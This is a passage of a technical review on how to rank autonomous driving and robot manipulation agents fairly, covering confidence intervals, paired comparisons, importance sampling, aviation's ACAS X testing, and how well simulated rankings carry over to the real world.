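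Earlier CARLA benchmarks typically test agents on the same scenarios they trained on, so a high score can reflect memorised patterns. The table shows success rates for seven learned agents, averaged over three evaluations. *BLUE* gives the relative change as 100 × (changed − familiar) / familiar.

| Agent | Familiar routes | Rank | Changed routes | Rank | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
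| PlanT 2.0 | 85.0% | 1 | 58.0% | 2 | −31.8% |
| SimLingo | 79.3% | 2 | 55.0% | 4 | −30.6% |
| TransFuser++ | 78.5% | 3 | 61.1% | 1 | −22.2% |
| HiP-AD | 70.7% | 4 | 56.7% | 3 | −19.8% |
| Orion | 52.0% | 5 | 46.0% | 5 | −11.5% |
| TCP | 39.1% | 6 | 31.4% | 6 | −19.7% |
| UniAD | 36.3% | 7 | 27.6% | 7 | −24.0% |

The average relative fall was 22.8%, or 15 percentage points. PlanT 2.0 lost first place to TransFuser++, and SimLingo dropped from second to fourth. SimLingo would be third on the changed routes if ranked by driving score, so the order still depends on the metric.

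The routes were passable or at least had a safe solution. Gerstenecker and colleagues extended the rule-based expert PDM-Lite to cover the new situations, and it succeeded on 95.3% of the changed routes. They wrote the extra rules for this test, so the small fall of 1.8% in PDM-Lite's performance doesn't show that rules generalise better.

The worst results came from situations that called for unfamiliar behaviour. In Bulat and colleagues' corridor, TransFuser++ stopped every time two parked cars blocked the road. In Fail2Drive, it did not stop reliably when trucks, vans or hay bales blocked the road. When the obstacle was a wall, usually printed with a picture of a road, the four strongest learned agents fell from near-perfect results to zero. TransFuser++ also has a laser scanner, which measures the distance to a wall whatever is printed on it.

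The changed routes are better for showing what an agent has learned than for estimating how often it would fail in use, because few cars will ever meet such a wall. An agent that stops for a blocked road only when the blockage looks familiar may also fail to stop for obstacles that nobody thought to include in the test.

### When the leading scores are all high

When planners score close to the maximum, easy scenes no longer distinguish them, and their ranking depends on the few failures that remain. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* that planners are already this close to the maximum on NAVSIM's score and Waymo's human ratings, and that both measures hide dangerous behaviour in rare situations.

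FluidTest compares a planner's trajectory with an expert's and asks people whether the planner's adds a threat. AI agents then sort the threats into 32 types, and people review the unclear cases. On 151 difficult Waymo scenes, the planner Poutine added at least one threat in 65% and the planner RAP in 51%. Poutine stayed closer to the expert's path on average, so ranking by displacement error would have put it above RAP. Even among trajectories in the highest band of Waymo's rating, 40% added a threat.

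The annotators were told to label any plausible future risk, including poor driving quality, so these percentages are not accident rates. Threats in the collision category appeared in 17% of Poutine's scenes and 9% of RAP's. RAP still does better than Poutine on this narrower measure, but the gap between the planners and the expert looks less alarming. The most consistent annotators were members of the research team.

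### Hidden routes, new sets and searches for failures

Hidden routes prevent memorisation, but they add little coverage if they contain the same types of scenario as the training data. Fail2Drive's rules forbid training on its routes, objects or scenario definitions. But all of these are public, so the rule depends on entrants' honesty, and developers who study the published failures may still build similar scenes for training.

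Replacing the scenarios regularly gives developers less time to adapt to them. Sun and colleagues run a test server with a closed set that changes over time. Scores from last year's set and this year's aren't comparable unless the organisers rerun the older agents or keep some scenarios in both sets.

Adversarial search can find failures that no fixed test set contains, and one valid failure shows that an agent has a problem. But a collection of such failures is a poor basis for ranking agents, because planners fail in different scenes. Sun and colleagues compared the scenes where five NAVSIM planners scored zero and found overlaps of only 17% to 44%.

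Suppose planners A and B each fail in 100 of 1,000 scenes and share 30 of those failures. Both have a success rate of 90%. On a test set made from A's failures, A scores 0% and B scores 70%. On a set made from B's failures, the scores are reversed.

Sun and colleagues see the small overlap as a fault in NAVSIM's score, because they think a good test should find scenes that are hard for every planner. But the overlap may be small because the planners have different weaknesses. Sun and colleagues report a larger overlap for FluidTest, where 73% of the scenes in which annotators found a threat from RAP also had one from Poutine. However, about half of all the scenes had a threat from Poutine, so chance alone would give an overlap of about 50%. For the worst tenth of scenes by displacement error, the overlap was 56%, compared with the 10% expected by chance.

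A fairer method is to search against every planner with the same number of runs, remove the artefacts, and test all the planners on the combined failures. In the example, A and B would then tie again, with 41% each on the 170 scenes. But if three of four planners share a design, the combined set will contain mostly that design's weaknesses, and the fourth planner will look better than it is. The 41% is also far below the true success rate of 90%. Testers can recover the true rate from a biased search only if they know how much the search changed each scene's chance of being picked, which is the idea behind importance sampling.

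## How many runs are needed to separate two agents or bound a rare accident

An agent's score can vary between runs even on a fixed list of scenarios. Bulat and colleagues got their scores of 53.7 and 32.2 for one agent in one CARLA scenario from five runs with the same traffic seed, the number that sets the simulator's random choices. The runs were identical until a collision, when the physics engine began to produce different results, even in two runs started with exactly the same command. A fixed seed therefore doesn't make CARLA repeatable, and scores probably vary most for agents that hit things. Isaac Sim, which the same researchers used for their warehouse robot, repeated its runs exactly on their equipment.

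The noise doesn't average out over a whole benchmark either. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* reports that identical agents submitted to the CARLA Leaderboard got scores more than one point apart. The winner of the 2024 challenge scored 6.9 and the runner-up 5.6, so rerunning the test might have closed much of the gap. The paper also credits filtering the training data with raising its agent's score from 5.2 to 5.6, but resubmitting the same agent can change the score by more than that.

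### Three sources of variation

An agent's average score has three sources of variation. Simulator noise is the variation between runs of the same agent in the same scenario. Scenario sampling adds variation because another set of routes of the same kind would give a different average. Training noise arises because two copies of the same network trained from different random starting values will drive differently.

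Suppose a researcher trains K copies of an agent and runs each copy r times in each of n scenarios. Let t be the standard deviation between trained copies, s between scenarios and e between repeated runs. In a simple model where every copy finds the same scenarios hard,

variance of the mean score = t²/K + s²/n + e²/(K·n·r)

The square root of this variance is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured average and the true one. The next table uses invented but plausible values of 2 points for t, 30 for s and 15 for e.

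| Test | Runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 220 scenarios, one copy, one run each | 220 | 3.0 |
| 220 scenarios, one copy, ten runs each | 2,200 | 2.9 |
| 2,200 scenarios, one copy, one run each | 2,200 | 2.1 |
| 220 scenarios, five copies, one run each | 1,100 | 2.3 |

Running every scenario ten times hardly helps, because it reduces only the smallest of the three terms. Using ten times as many different scenarios helps much more, and so does training four extra copies.

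Which terms matter depends on the claim. A developer choosing between two finished programs can ignore training noise, because no other trained copy will go into the cars, but a researcher who says that one training method beats another must account for it. Anyone who cares only about the listed scenarios can ignore scenario sampling.

The same method can score very differently from one training run to the next. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) trained eight reinforcement learning methods with 20 seeds each on eight simulated robot tasks. They measured the half-width of the 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that it would contain the true average in 95% of repeated experiments. The half-width was about 90% of the average score with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five, and it shrank slowly after that. On two tasks, the first three runs happened to agree,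 so the interval from three seeds was narrower than the one from 20 and did not show how much scores could vary.

An interval computed from five seeds may still be unreliable, even if it is narrow. Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, tested this by running every pairing of eight algorithms and 14 environments about 334,000 times, which gave them nearly exact averages. They then drew small samples from these runs and checked how often the usual bootstrap intervals, which are computed by repeatedly resampling the observed results, contained the true values. With all environments weighted equally, the intervals became reliable only somewhere between 50 and 100 seeds, while highly cited papers have often used one, three or five.

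Driving benchmarks have the same problem on a smaller scale. Bulat and colleagues tested three saved versions of PlanT 2.0, which had decision accuracies of 0.56, 0.50 and 0.47. TransFuser++, at 0.49, ranks below two of them and above the third.

### The interval for a difference

Bench2Drive's success rate is a convenient example because each of its 220 routes counts as a pass or a failure. In the results that Wang and colleagues collected, SparseDriveV2 has a success rate of 70.00% (154 routes) and SimLingo has 67.27% (148 routes), a difference of six routes.

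If agents A and B have success rates p_A and p_B on n routes each, an approximate 95% interval for the difference is

(p_A − p_B) ± 1.96 · √[ p_A(1 − p_A)/n + p_B(1 − p_B)/n ]

Here the square root is 0.044, so the interval is 2.7 ± 8.7 points, or from about −6 to +11. SimLingo could plausibly score higher on a new set of similar routes. The formula covers scenario sampling and simulator noise but not training noise, so the interval applies to these two trained agents, not to the methods that produced them.

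The ranking does separate agents that are further apart. DriveSuprim passed 60.00% of the routes, and the interval for SparseDriveV2's ten-point lead over it runs from 1 to 19 points. At these success rates, a lead on 220 routes must be nearly nine points for the interval to exclude zero. If the true difference were 2.7 points, a tester would need about 4,500 routes per agent for an 80% chance of detecting it, which is 20 times as many as Bench2Drive has.

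### Pairing by scenario

The formula assumes that the two agents drove unrelated sets of routes, but they drove the same ones, and a hard route is often hard for both. Comparing the agents route by route removes this shared variation.

Let b be the number of routes that only A passes and c the number that only B passes. Routes that both pass or both fail don't affect the difference, and the interval becomes

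(b − c)/n ± 1.96 · √[ b + c − (b − c)²/n ] / n

For SparseDriveV2 and SimLingo, b − c is 6, but the published success rates don't give b and c separately. The table shows three possible pairs of values.

| Only SparseDriveV2 passes | Only SimLingo passes | 95% interval for the difference, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 44 | −5.9 to +11.4 |
| 18 | 12 | −2.1 to +7.6 |
| 6 | 0 | +0.6 to +4.9 |

The first row is roughly what would happen if the two agents failed independently, in which case pairing gains nothing. In the last row, SparseDriveV2 passes every route that SimLingo passes and six more, which is fairly good evidence that it is better. The formula is rough with so few disagreements, but an exact calculation gives a 3% chance of a split at least that uneven between equally good agents. The same two success rates can therefore mean either a tie or a real lead. Benchmark organizers could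 settle which it is by publishing each agent's result on every route.

For scores that aren't simply pass or fail, the tester subtracts one agent's score from the other's on each route and calculates the standard error of those differences. If the two agents' scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.8 across routes, pairing cuts the variance of the difference to a fifth of its unpaired value. Pairing should help more with two versions of one planner, which tend to share weaknesses, than with planners of different designs, which often fail in different scenes.

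### Repeated runs are not new scenarios

A tester could run each of the 220 routes five times and put 1,100 into the unpaired formula. The interval would shrink to about −1 to +7, but if each agent does the same thing every time on a given route, the extra 880 runs contain no new information. In general, n scenarios with r runs each are worth about

n·r / (1 + (r − 1)·ρ)

independent runs, where ρ is the correlation between two runs of the same scenario. With ρ at 0.8, the 1,100 runs are worth 262. A simple way to avoid the mistake is to average the runs of each scenario first and then calculate the interval from the 220 averages.

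Robot benchmarks make this easy to see, because they often repeat each task many times. Yang, Dagli and colleagues (2026), in *RoboLab*, tested five robot-control models on 120 simulated pick-and-place tasks, with ten attempts at each. The best model, π0.5, completed 28.0% of its 1,200 attempts, and the second-best, π0-FAST, completed 15.5%. If the attempts were independent, the interval for this difference would be 9 to 16 points. In the worst case, where all ten attempts at a task end the same way, the effective sample is only 120 and the interval widens to 2 to 23 points, which still excludes zero.

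Lower in the ranking, GR00T N1.6 succeeded in 7.2% of attempts and π0 in 5.0%. If the attempts are treated as independent, the interval for the difference is 0.3 to 4.1 points, but in the worst case it is −4 to +8. Whether the results separate these two models depends on how much outcomes vary within a task, which the overall success rates don't show.

Results for single tasks are much less certain. Yang and colleagues warn that with ten attempts, the interval around a success rate near 50% is about ±30 points. They recommend at least 100 attempts for comparing models on one task or resolving differences of less than ten points. With 100 attempts per model, the interval for each model narrows to ±10 points, but the interval for the difference between two models is ±14, so separating models ten points apart near 50% takes nearly 200 attempts each.

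In the same benchmark, the success rate of π0.5 fell to zero on long tasks but recovered to about 20% on those with exactly seven steps. The recovery could easily have misled readers, because most of the seven-step results came from a single task, putting cubes and blocks in a bin, which repeats one simple movement. More attempts at that task would have measured the recovery more precisely, but would not have shown whether it extends to other seven-step tasks.

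### Reporting a tie

If the interval for the difference between two agents' scores includes zero, the test hasn't shown which agent is better. A leaderboard should then give them the same rank or print the interval beside the scores. The top four success rates in Wang and colleagues' list, from 67.27% to 71.40%, are tied by that standard.

A tie of this kind doesn't show that the agents are equally good. To claim that, the tester has to choose beforehand how large a difference would matter, say three points, and show that the whole interval for the difference lies between −3 and +3. The interval of −6 to +11 extends past both limits and includes zero, so it doesn't show that the agents are equal or that one is better.

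Two agents' separate intervals can overlap even when the difference between the agents is statistically clear, so checking for overlap, as readers often do, is too strict a test. Bulat and colleagues report a decision accuracy of 0.74 (interval 0.67 to 0.81) for the rule-based expert and 0.60 (0.53 to 0.68) for TransFuser v6, and they treat the order at the top as unsettled because these intervals overlap slightly. But combining the two standard errors gives an interval of roughly 0.04 to 0.24 for the difference, so the expert's lead is probably real on these scenarios. The interval for TransFuser v6's lead over PlanT 2.0 does include zero. Their bootstrap resamples runs within the chosen scenarios, so none of these intervals accounts for uncertainty from the choice of obstacles.

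Long leaderboards need a stricter standard, because 15 agents make 105 pairs. If all 15 were equally good, about five pairs would still look different at the 95% level. Jordan and colleagues allow for this by widening each confidence interval. They then count the algorithms whose intervals overlap the leader's, any of which could be the best. Reporting this group would be more accurate than naming a single winner.

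### When no accident has happened

Serious accidents may not occur at all in a test, so there may be no failures to compare. The number of clean runs still limits how dangerous the agent can be. If each run independently has a probability p of an accident, the probability of n runs without one is

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−np)

The largest p that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence makes this probability 5%. Solving e^(−np) = 0.05 gives np = −ln 0.05 = 2.996, so

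upper limit on p ≈ 3/n

If an agent drives all 220 Bench2Drive routes without hitting a pedestrian, it could still hit one on up to 1.4% of such routes. This estimate comes from the rule of three, which sets the 95% upper bound at three divided by the number of runs. Since the routes are about 150 metres long, the agent could hit a pedestrian as often as every 11 kilometres. Two agents that hit no pedestrians on this test are tied on that measure, even if one is a hundred times more dangerous than the other.

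The same calculation gives the best-known figure in Kalra and Paddock, who asked how far autonomous cars would have to drive to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. In the United States in 2013, about 1.09 people died per 100 million miles driven. The required distance without a death is therefore

2.996 / (1.09 / 100 million) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover the roughly 275 million miles required. One death on the way would raise the requirement to 435 million miles. Changing the software also weakens the evidence, because a different agent drove the earlier miles.

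Driving 275 million miles without a death would show only that autonomous cars are probably no worse than human drivers. Estimating their death rate to within 20% requires observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Ranking two agents can take even more driving. If one causes deaths at the human rate and the other at 80% of it, each would need about 16 billion miles before a confidence interval around the expected difference excluded zero. Kalra and Paddock conclude that demonstrating reliability would take hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions, and that existing fleets would need tens or hundreds of years to drive them.

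### What billions of simulated miles leave out

A simulator can produce billions of miles in much less time, which makes the sampling error as small as the developer can afford. The error in an estimated accident rate has two parts:

estimate − real rate = (estimate − rate in the simulator) + (rate in the simulator − real rate)

More runs reduce only the sampling error. The error from the simulator's physics, sensor images, road users and mix of scenarios is the same after a billion miles as after a thousand.

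Suppose an agent causes ten deaths per billion miles on real roads but only one per billion in simulation, because the simulator leaves out pedestrians in dark clothing. After 100 billion simulated miles, the tester has seen about 100 deaths and reports a 95% interval of 0.8 to 1.2 per billion. The interval is correct for the simulator, but the real rate is more than eight times its upper end.

Some of these errors don't affect the ranking, such as one that understates both agents' accident rates by the same factor. But the order can be wrong if the missing pedestrians matter more to an agent that relies on cameras than to one with a laser scanner. Simulating more miles would then only make the tester more confident in the wrong order.

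### Importance sampling

Even in simulation, most runs in which nothing happens are wasted. Importance sampling draws dangerous scenarios more often than they occur and corrects for this afterwards. Let D(x) be the probability of scenario x in the intended use, Q(x) its probability in the test, and f(x) equal to 1 if the run ends in an accident and 0 otherwise. The estimated accident rate is

p̂ = (1/n) · Σ f(xᵢ) · w(xᵢ), with w(x) = D(x)/Q(x)

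A scenario drawn 500 times too often gets a weight of 1/500. The extra draws and the smaller weights cancel on average, so the estimate is unbiased if Q gives some probability to every scenario in which the agent could have an accident.

For example, a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van on one trip in 1,000. The agent hits the pedestrian in 10% of these cases and never crashes otherwise, so its true accident rate is 1 in 10,000 trips. In 10,000 ordinary runs, the tester expects one accident on average but may well see none or three.

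Now the tester puts the pedestrian in half of the 10,000 runs. Each of those runs has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, and the tester expects about 500 accidents:

p̂ = 500 × 0.002 / 10,000 = 0.0001

The estimate is correct, with a standard error of about 4% of its value, compared with 100% for ordinary sampling. Ordinary sampling would need about five million runs to reach the same standard error.

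The method depends on knowing D. If pedestrians actually step out on three trips in 1,000, the weights and the estimated rate are both a third of what they should be. The interval is just as narrow as before, so the error can't be detected from its width.

Weighted estimates can also be misleading when D is right but Q concentrates on the wrong scenarios. Suppose the agent also crashes on 1 in 10,000 ordinary trips, so its true rate is about 2 in 10,000. The tester expects trouble only from pedestrians, so uses 9,990 of the 10,000 runs for them and leaves ten for ordinary driving, each with a weight of 999. In 99.9% of such tests, no ordinary run crashes, and the estimate is about 1 in 10,000, half the true rate. In the other 0.1%, a crash raises the estimate to about 1 in 10. The estimates average out to the true rate over many tests, but almost every test gives an estimate that is too low,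 with a narrow interval.

A useful warning sign is the effective sample size, which Yang and colleagues calculate in *RoboLab* when they correct for uneven sampling of camera positions:

effective sample size = 1 / Σ w̄ᵢ²

Here the weights w̄ᵢ are scaled to add up to 1. Out of 10,000 runs, the effective sample size is 10 in the bad test and about 5,000 in the good one, even though the good test estimated the accident rate far better than 10,000 ordinary runs would have. Effective sample size is therefore better for detecting a few dominant weights than for judging the precision of an accident rate.

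Testers can keep every weight at or below 10 by drawing a tenth of the scenarios from D itself and calculating the weights from the combined distribution. In a ranking, the combined distribution should also include scenarios from a search against each agent, or the ranking will usually favour the agents that nobody searched against.

### How aviation compares collision-avoidance systems

Aviation engineers have long ranked safety software by how it handles rare events. Large airliners carry TCAS, a system that tracks nearby aircraft and tells pilots to climb, descend or level off if there is a risk of collision. Its rules are handwritten. Its designated successor, ACAS X, uses a table that a computer calculates in advance by minimising the expected penalty for near-collisions and unnecessary alerts.

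Engineers test both on an encounter model, which describes statistically how pairs of aircraft fly in the minute or so before they come close. Kochenderfer (2008) describes one of three such models from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. It covers encounters in which air traffic control would probably intervene beforehand. Separate models cover aircraft without transponders and those flying under visual rules. Engineers draw encounters from the model and simulate each one with and without the avoidance system. To test version 7.1 of TCAS, Lincoln Laboratory (2009) used 500,000 sampled encounters and varied which aircraft carried the system and how the pilots responded.

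The main safety measure is the risk ratio:

risk ratio = probability of a near-collision with the system / probability without it

Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson (2013), in *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System*, define a near-collision as two aircraft coming within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. They compared TCAS and ACAS X on millions of encounters from a model based on nine months of US radar data. Both systems flew the same encounters, so their results are paired, as they are when cars drive the same routes.

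| | Induced | Unresolved | Total risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCAS | 1.62% | 1.90% | 3.60% |
| ACAS X | 0.81% | 0.67% | 1.48% |

TCAS leaves 3.6% of the original risk, and ACAS X leaves 1.48%, which is 59% lower. More than half of the remaining risk with ACAS X comes from induced near-collisions, which happen only because the system intervened. The total risk doesn't separate these from unresolved near-collisions, which happen with or without the system.

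Sampling error is negligible at this scale. If 100,000 encounters would have ended in a near-collision without any system, about 3,600 would still do so with TCAS and about 1,480 with ACAS X. The difference is 2,120, with a margin of error of about 140. With only 1,000 such encounters, the difference would be 21, with a margin of error of 14.

The risk ratio is also unaffected by one kind of modelling error. If the encounter model makes all near-collisions twice as common as they really are, the numerator and denominator both double. The ratio can still be wrong if the model has the wrong mix of encounters. The ratio also doesn't give the number of collisions per flight hour.

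A system could lower its risk ratio by alerting constantly, so engineers report alert rates too. Holland and colleagues measured these on more than 100,000 real encounters recorded around busy US airports, because a model built to produce near-collisions is a poor guide to alert rates on normal flights. The first three versions of ACAS X gave fewer alerts than TCAS but more of the disruptive alerts that instruct a pilot to climb or descend. After six more rounds of tuning, ACAS X gave 28% fewer disruptive alerts than TCAS. The paper reports the fall in all alerts as 50% in its results section but 59% in its abstract.

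The engineers had tuned ACAS X over nine rounds against these same measures, so a later test on other data is valuable. EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) compared a newer version with TCAS on European encounters. ACAS X gave about 60% fewer alerts. It was 16–24% safer when pilots followed the instructions and about 47% safer when one pilot didn't, so the size of its lead depended heavily on the assumed pilot behaviour. The lead when pilots complied was also well below the earlier 59%, though the software and the encounters had both changed.

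The simulated encounters represented about 30 billion flight hours. EUROCONTROL built the model from just over 12 million hours of radar data, almost all from 2015 and 2016, so the test contained about 2,500 simulated hours for every recorded one. The model can recombine the recorded data into new encounters, but it doesn't reflect later changes in air traffic. The report therefore recommends monitoring ACAS X in service.

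Even with 30 billion hours, some comparisons remained uncertain. EUROCONTROL aimed for 95% confidence but didn't have the resources to reach it for every measure. In one type of level-off encounter, ACAS X gave six alerts to slowly climbing or descending aircraft and TCAS gave one, a difference that could easily be chance. ACAS X also failed to give pilots a five-second warning before an instruction in 104 encounters, compared with 71 for TCAS, and that difference is probably real.

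TCAS was also safer than ACAS X between 5,000 and 13,500 feet when both aircraft carried an avoidance system. This disadvantage was about a tenth of ACAS X's overall advantage, and EUROCONTROL recommended accepting ACAS X. But TCAS could rank higher for an operator whose aircraft spent most of their time at those heights among similarly equipped traffic.

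## Whether the simulated order holds in the real world

A simulated ranking of planners or collision-avoidance systems is useful only if the agents would rank in the same order on real roads or in the air.

People claim three different things for simulators. One is that a simulator reproduces a particular drive, so the simulated car brakes and swerves where the real one did. Another is that it predicts how often an agent will fail in real use. The third, and the only one a ranking depends on, is that the better agent in reality gets the higher score in simulation.

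To see why an order can be right when the failure rates are wrong, let R be an agent's real success rate and e the simulator's error for that agent. Then

simulated lead of A over B = (R_A − R_B) + (e_A − e_B)

Suppose agent A succeeds in 80% of real-world runs and agent B in 70%. If the simulator is too hard and takes 20 points off both, they score 60% and 50%. Both rates are badly wrong, but A still leads because the errors are equal. If A depends on a visual detail that the simulator draws poorly, A might lose 25 points and B only 10, which would put B ahead by 60% to 55%. The order is correct as long as the errors differ by less than the real gap, which can happen even in a poor simulator if the gap is large. A good simulator may still misrank agents whose real success rates are close.

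### Robots that slid along walls

Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, tested a simulated order directly, using nine agents that steer a small wheeled robot to a given point in a room. They arranged cardboard obstacles in a laboratory in three layouts, scanned each layout in 3D and loaded the scans into a simulator called Habitat. Each agent made 45 runs in the laboratory and 45 in the simulator. The real runs took 40.5 hours, and the simulated runs took less than a minute.

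With settings close to those of a public 2019 Habitat competition, the Pearson correlation between the agents' success rates in simulation and on a real robot was 0.18. Pearson's coefficient is 1 when the two sets of scores lie on a rising straight line and about 0 when they are unrelated. Nearly every agent succeeded in almost all its simulated runs, but success rates on the robot varied widely.

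The correlation was higher, at 0.60, on a finer measure that scores a failed run as zero and a successful run as the length of the shortest route divided by the distance travelled. Even so, 9 of the 36 pairs of agents were in a different order on the robot than in simulation.

Much of the problem came from collisions. An agent that hit a wall in Habitat slid along it, whereas the real robot stopped when its bumper touched something. Habitat measured each slide as a straight line from start to end, which could pass through the obstacle, so an agent could get credit for a route shorter than the shortest possible one. The table shows the finer measure before and after Kadian and colleagues switched sliding off. Noise means random errors added to the agent's movements during training.

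| Sensor and training noise | Trained with sliding | Real robot | Simulator, sliding on | Simulator, sliding off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth, 1.0 | no | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Estimated depth, 1.0 | no | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Depth, none | yes | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Colour, none | yes | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Depth, 0.5 | no | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Estimated depth, none | yes | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
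| Estimated depth, 0.5 | no | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Colour, 1.0 | no | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.42 |
| Colour, 0.5 | no | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

With sliding on, eight of the nine agents scored 5 to 25 points higher in simulation than on the robot. An agent that came sixth on the robot tied for second in simulation. With sliding off, the correlation rose to 0.875 on the finer measure and to 0.844 for success, and the number of reversed pairs fell from nine to five. The best agent on the robot came first in both versions of the simulator, though with sliding on it led by only 0.01.

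The improved correlations are probably somewhat too high. Kadian and colleagues tried sliding on and off with 11 levels of movement noise and kept the combination that gave the highest correlation for these nine agents in this one room. They did not test the chosen settings on new agents. Removing sliding was justified independently of the correlation, since real robots can't do it. Setting the noise to zero is harder to defend on physical grounds, because real motors are never that exact. They suspect that their noise model did not match the robot.

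Some of the remaining reversals may also be due to chance rather than the simulator. At a success rate near 60%, the standard error over 45 runs is 7 points, and five of the agents have success rates within 8 points of each other on the real robot.

### Robot arms and the size of a mistake

Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, asked the same question about robot arms that pick up cans and open drawers. They wanted agents that do better on the real robot to also do better in their simulator, SIMPLER, which is not meant to copy reality exactly.

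The researchers first replayed recorded commands in the simulator and adjusted the joints' stiffness and damping until the simulated arm followed the recorded path. They then pasted photographs of the real background behind the simulated scene and recoloured the objects and the arm to match.

To measure how well the order held, they proposed the mean maximum rank violation, or MMRV. For each agent i, the tester looks at every agent j that the simulator puts on the wrong side of it and takes the largest real gap:

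MMRV = (1/N) · Σᵢ maxⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ|, counting only pairs in the wrong order

MMRV is zero if every pair is in the right order. Suppose three agents really succeed in 80%, 50% and 45% of runs. A simulator that swaps the last two has an MMRV of (0 + 0.05 + 0.05)/3, or 0.03, and one that swaps the first two has an MMRV of 0.20. Spearman's rank correlation is 0.5 in both cases, although the first mistake would hardly matter to a developer and the second would lead them to install a much worse agent.

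Across six agents and three kinds of task, SIMPLER's scores had an average correlation of 0.924 with real-world results and an average MMRV of 0.056. An open-loop test, which compares the agents' actions with recorded human ones, did worse, with a correlation of 0.308 and an MMRV of 0.375. Two of the six agents were early versions of one model, saved at the very start of its training and 15% of the way through. Any reasonable simulator should rank a barely trained model near the bottom, so the result is weaker evidence that SIMPLER can rank agents of similar quality.

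Making a simulator look more realistic does not always improve the order. On the drawer tasks, with three agents, the MMRV was 0.087 with no visual matching. It rose to 0.142 when Li and colleagues matched the background and the drawer but not the arm, and fell to 0.050 when they matched everything. They suspect that a scene with mismatched parts disrupts the agents more than one that looks artificial throughout.

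Some agents were more sensitive to the arm's appearance than others. Octo-Base succeeded in none of its runs with the original simulated arm and in 29.3% with one of the recoloured arms, while RT-1-X was much less affected. Li and colleagues checked this on the real robot by covering its arm in gift wrap, and Octo-Base's performance fell more than RT-1-X's.

### Scanned scenes and altered agents

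SIMPLER's pasted backgrounds work only with a fixed camera, and most newer robot agents also use a camera on the wrist. *PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) therefore rebuilt whole scenes from a few minutes of video, using Gaussian splatting for the images and an ordinary physics simulator for contact. It compared four widely used models in six real scenes and their simulated copies, with 20 real runs and 50 simulated runs per model in each scene. The correlation between real and simulated results averaged 0.9 and was 0.81 in the worst scene.

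An older benchmark, Libero, was much worse at ranking the same models. Nearly all of them scored between 90% and 95% on it, even after fine-tuning for the benchmark, although some performed well on the real robot and others performed poorly.

PolaRiS achieved its high correlation only after Jain and colleagues briefly trained every model on about 350 simulated demonstrations from other scenes. Without this step, the correlation was too low to rank the models. Small differences in lighting and shadows seem to be the main cause of the low correlation, because the models also had trouble when a real robot carried out the movements and only the images were simulated. Too much of this training lowered the correlation again.

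The program in the simulator therefore now differs slightly from the one that will run on the robot. The difference is probably harmless when the agents are as far apart as these four. It matters more to a developer choosing between two nearly identical versions, since the extra training could help one more than the other.

*MESA* (2026) goes further by training each type of model on its own simulated data before the test. The resulting order broadly agrees with RoboArena, a real-world benchmark in which people judge pairs of robot models without knowing which is which, though two models in the middle change places. The versions trained on real data succeeded too rarely in *MESA* to be ranked. The agreement is therefore evidence about which design is better, but a developer still can't use *MESA* to rank a finished robot program.

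*SimFoundry* (2026) reports a mean correlation of 0.911 between its automatically built scenes and real tests. PolaRiS's correlation was more than 0.59 lower with the same agents. *SimFoundry* notes that PolaRiS improves with its extra training, so the gap probably has more to do with that training than with the quality of the scenes.

Soft objects such as rope are harder to simulate than cans and drawers. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) followed agents through training instead of comparing only finished ones. In a toy-packing task, one agent's success rate peaked after 5,000 training iterations and had fallen sharply by 7,000, both in simulation and on the robot. A developer could therefore have used the simulator to decide when to stop training. The study had only 16 to 27 runs for each saved version, too few to confirm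 smaller differences.

### Learned world models

A learned world model replaces the physics simulator with a video generator, which takes the current camera images and the robot's next movement and produces the images that should follow. The agent responds to those images, and the process repeats.

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) compares eight versions of Google DeepMind's model for a two-armed robot. The researchers ran the versions on 80 combinations of scene and instruction, both on the real robot and in a world model that generates video, and human judges scored the generated videos. The predicted success rates were too low, but the predicted order was right. The rates were probably low partly because the videos contain errors, such as an object appearing from nowhere, which could spoil runs that would otherwise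 have succeeded.

*Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) reports the opposite error. On three of four tasks, agents tended to do slightly better in the world model than in reality, but simulated and real scores were still strongly correlated. Both simulators gave useful comparisons even though one was too hard and the other too easy, which is consistent with the formula at the start of this section.

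World models can also reveal specific failures. Choromanski and colleagues edited hazards into the starting images. The agent touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and closed a laptop on a pair of scissors when told to close the laptop. The researchers then rebuilt the scenes with props, and the real robot behaved the same way. A failure confirmed this way is a reason to fix the agent, whatever its rank.

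*RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest correlation. They took the opening images from real RoboArena tests and had eight models continue from them in a world model, for a total of 4,186 runs. GPT-4o scored each run from 0 to 5, with partial credit so that a model still earned points for what it had done before the generated video went wrong. The scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.989 and a Spearman correlation of 0.970 with the RoboArena leaderboard. The whole test took 100 hours on one high-end graphics processor.

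*AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) reports a very different result on the same real-world benchmark. For six RoboArena models whose real scores lay between 0.350 and 0.459, the correlation with a world model's scores was only 0.05. Jain and colleagues had also found that an openly available world model ranked robot models in clearly wrong orders, because objects changed unpredictably when the robot touched them. The quality of the world model and the choice of agents both help explain the difference.

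### What a correlation from eight agents can bear

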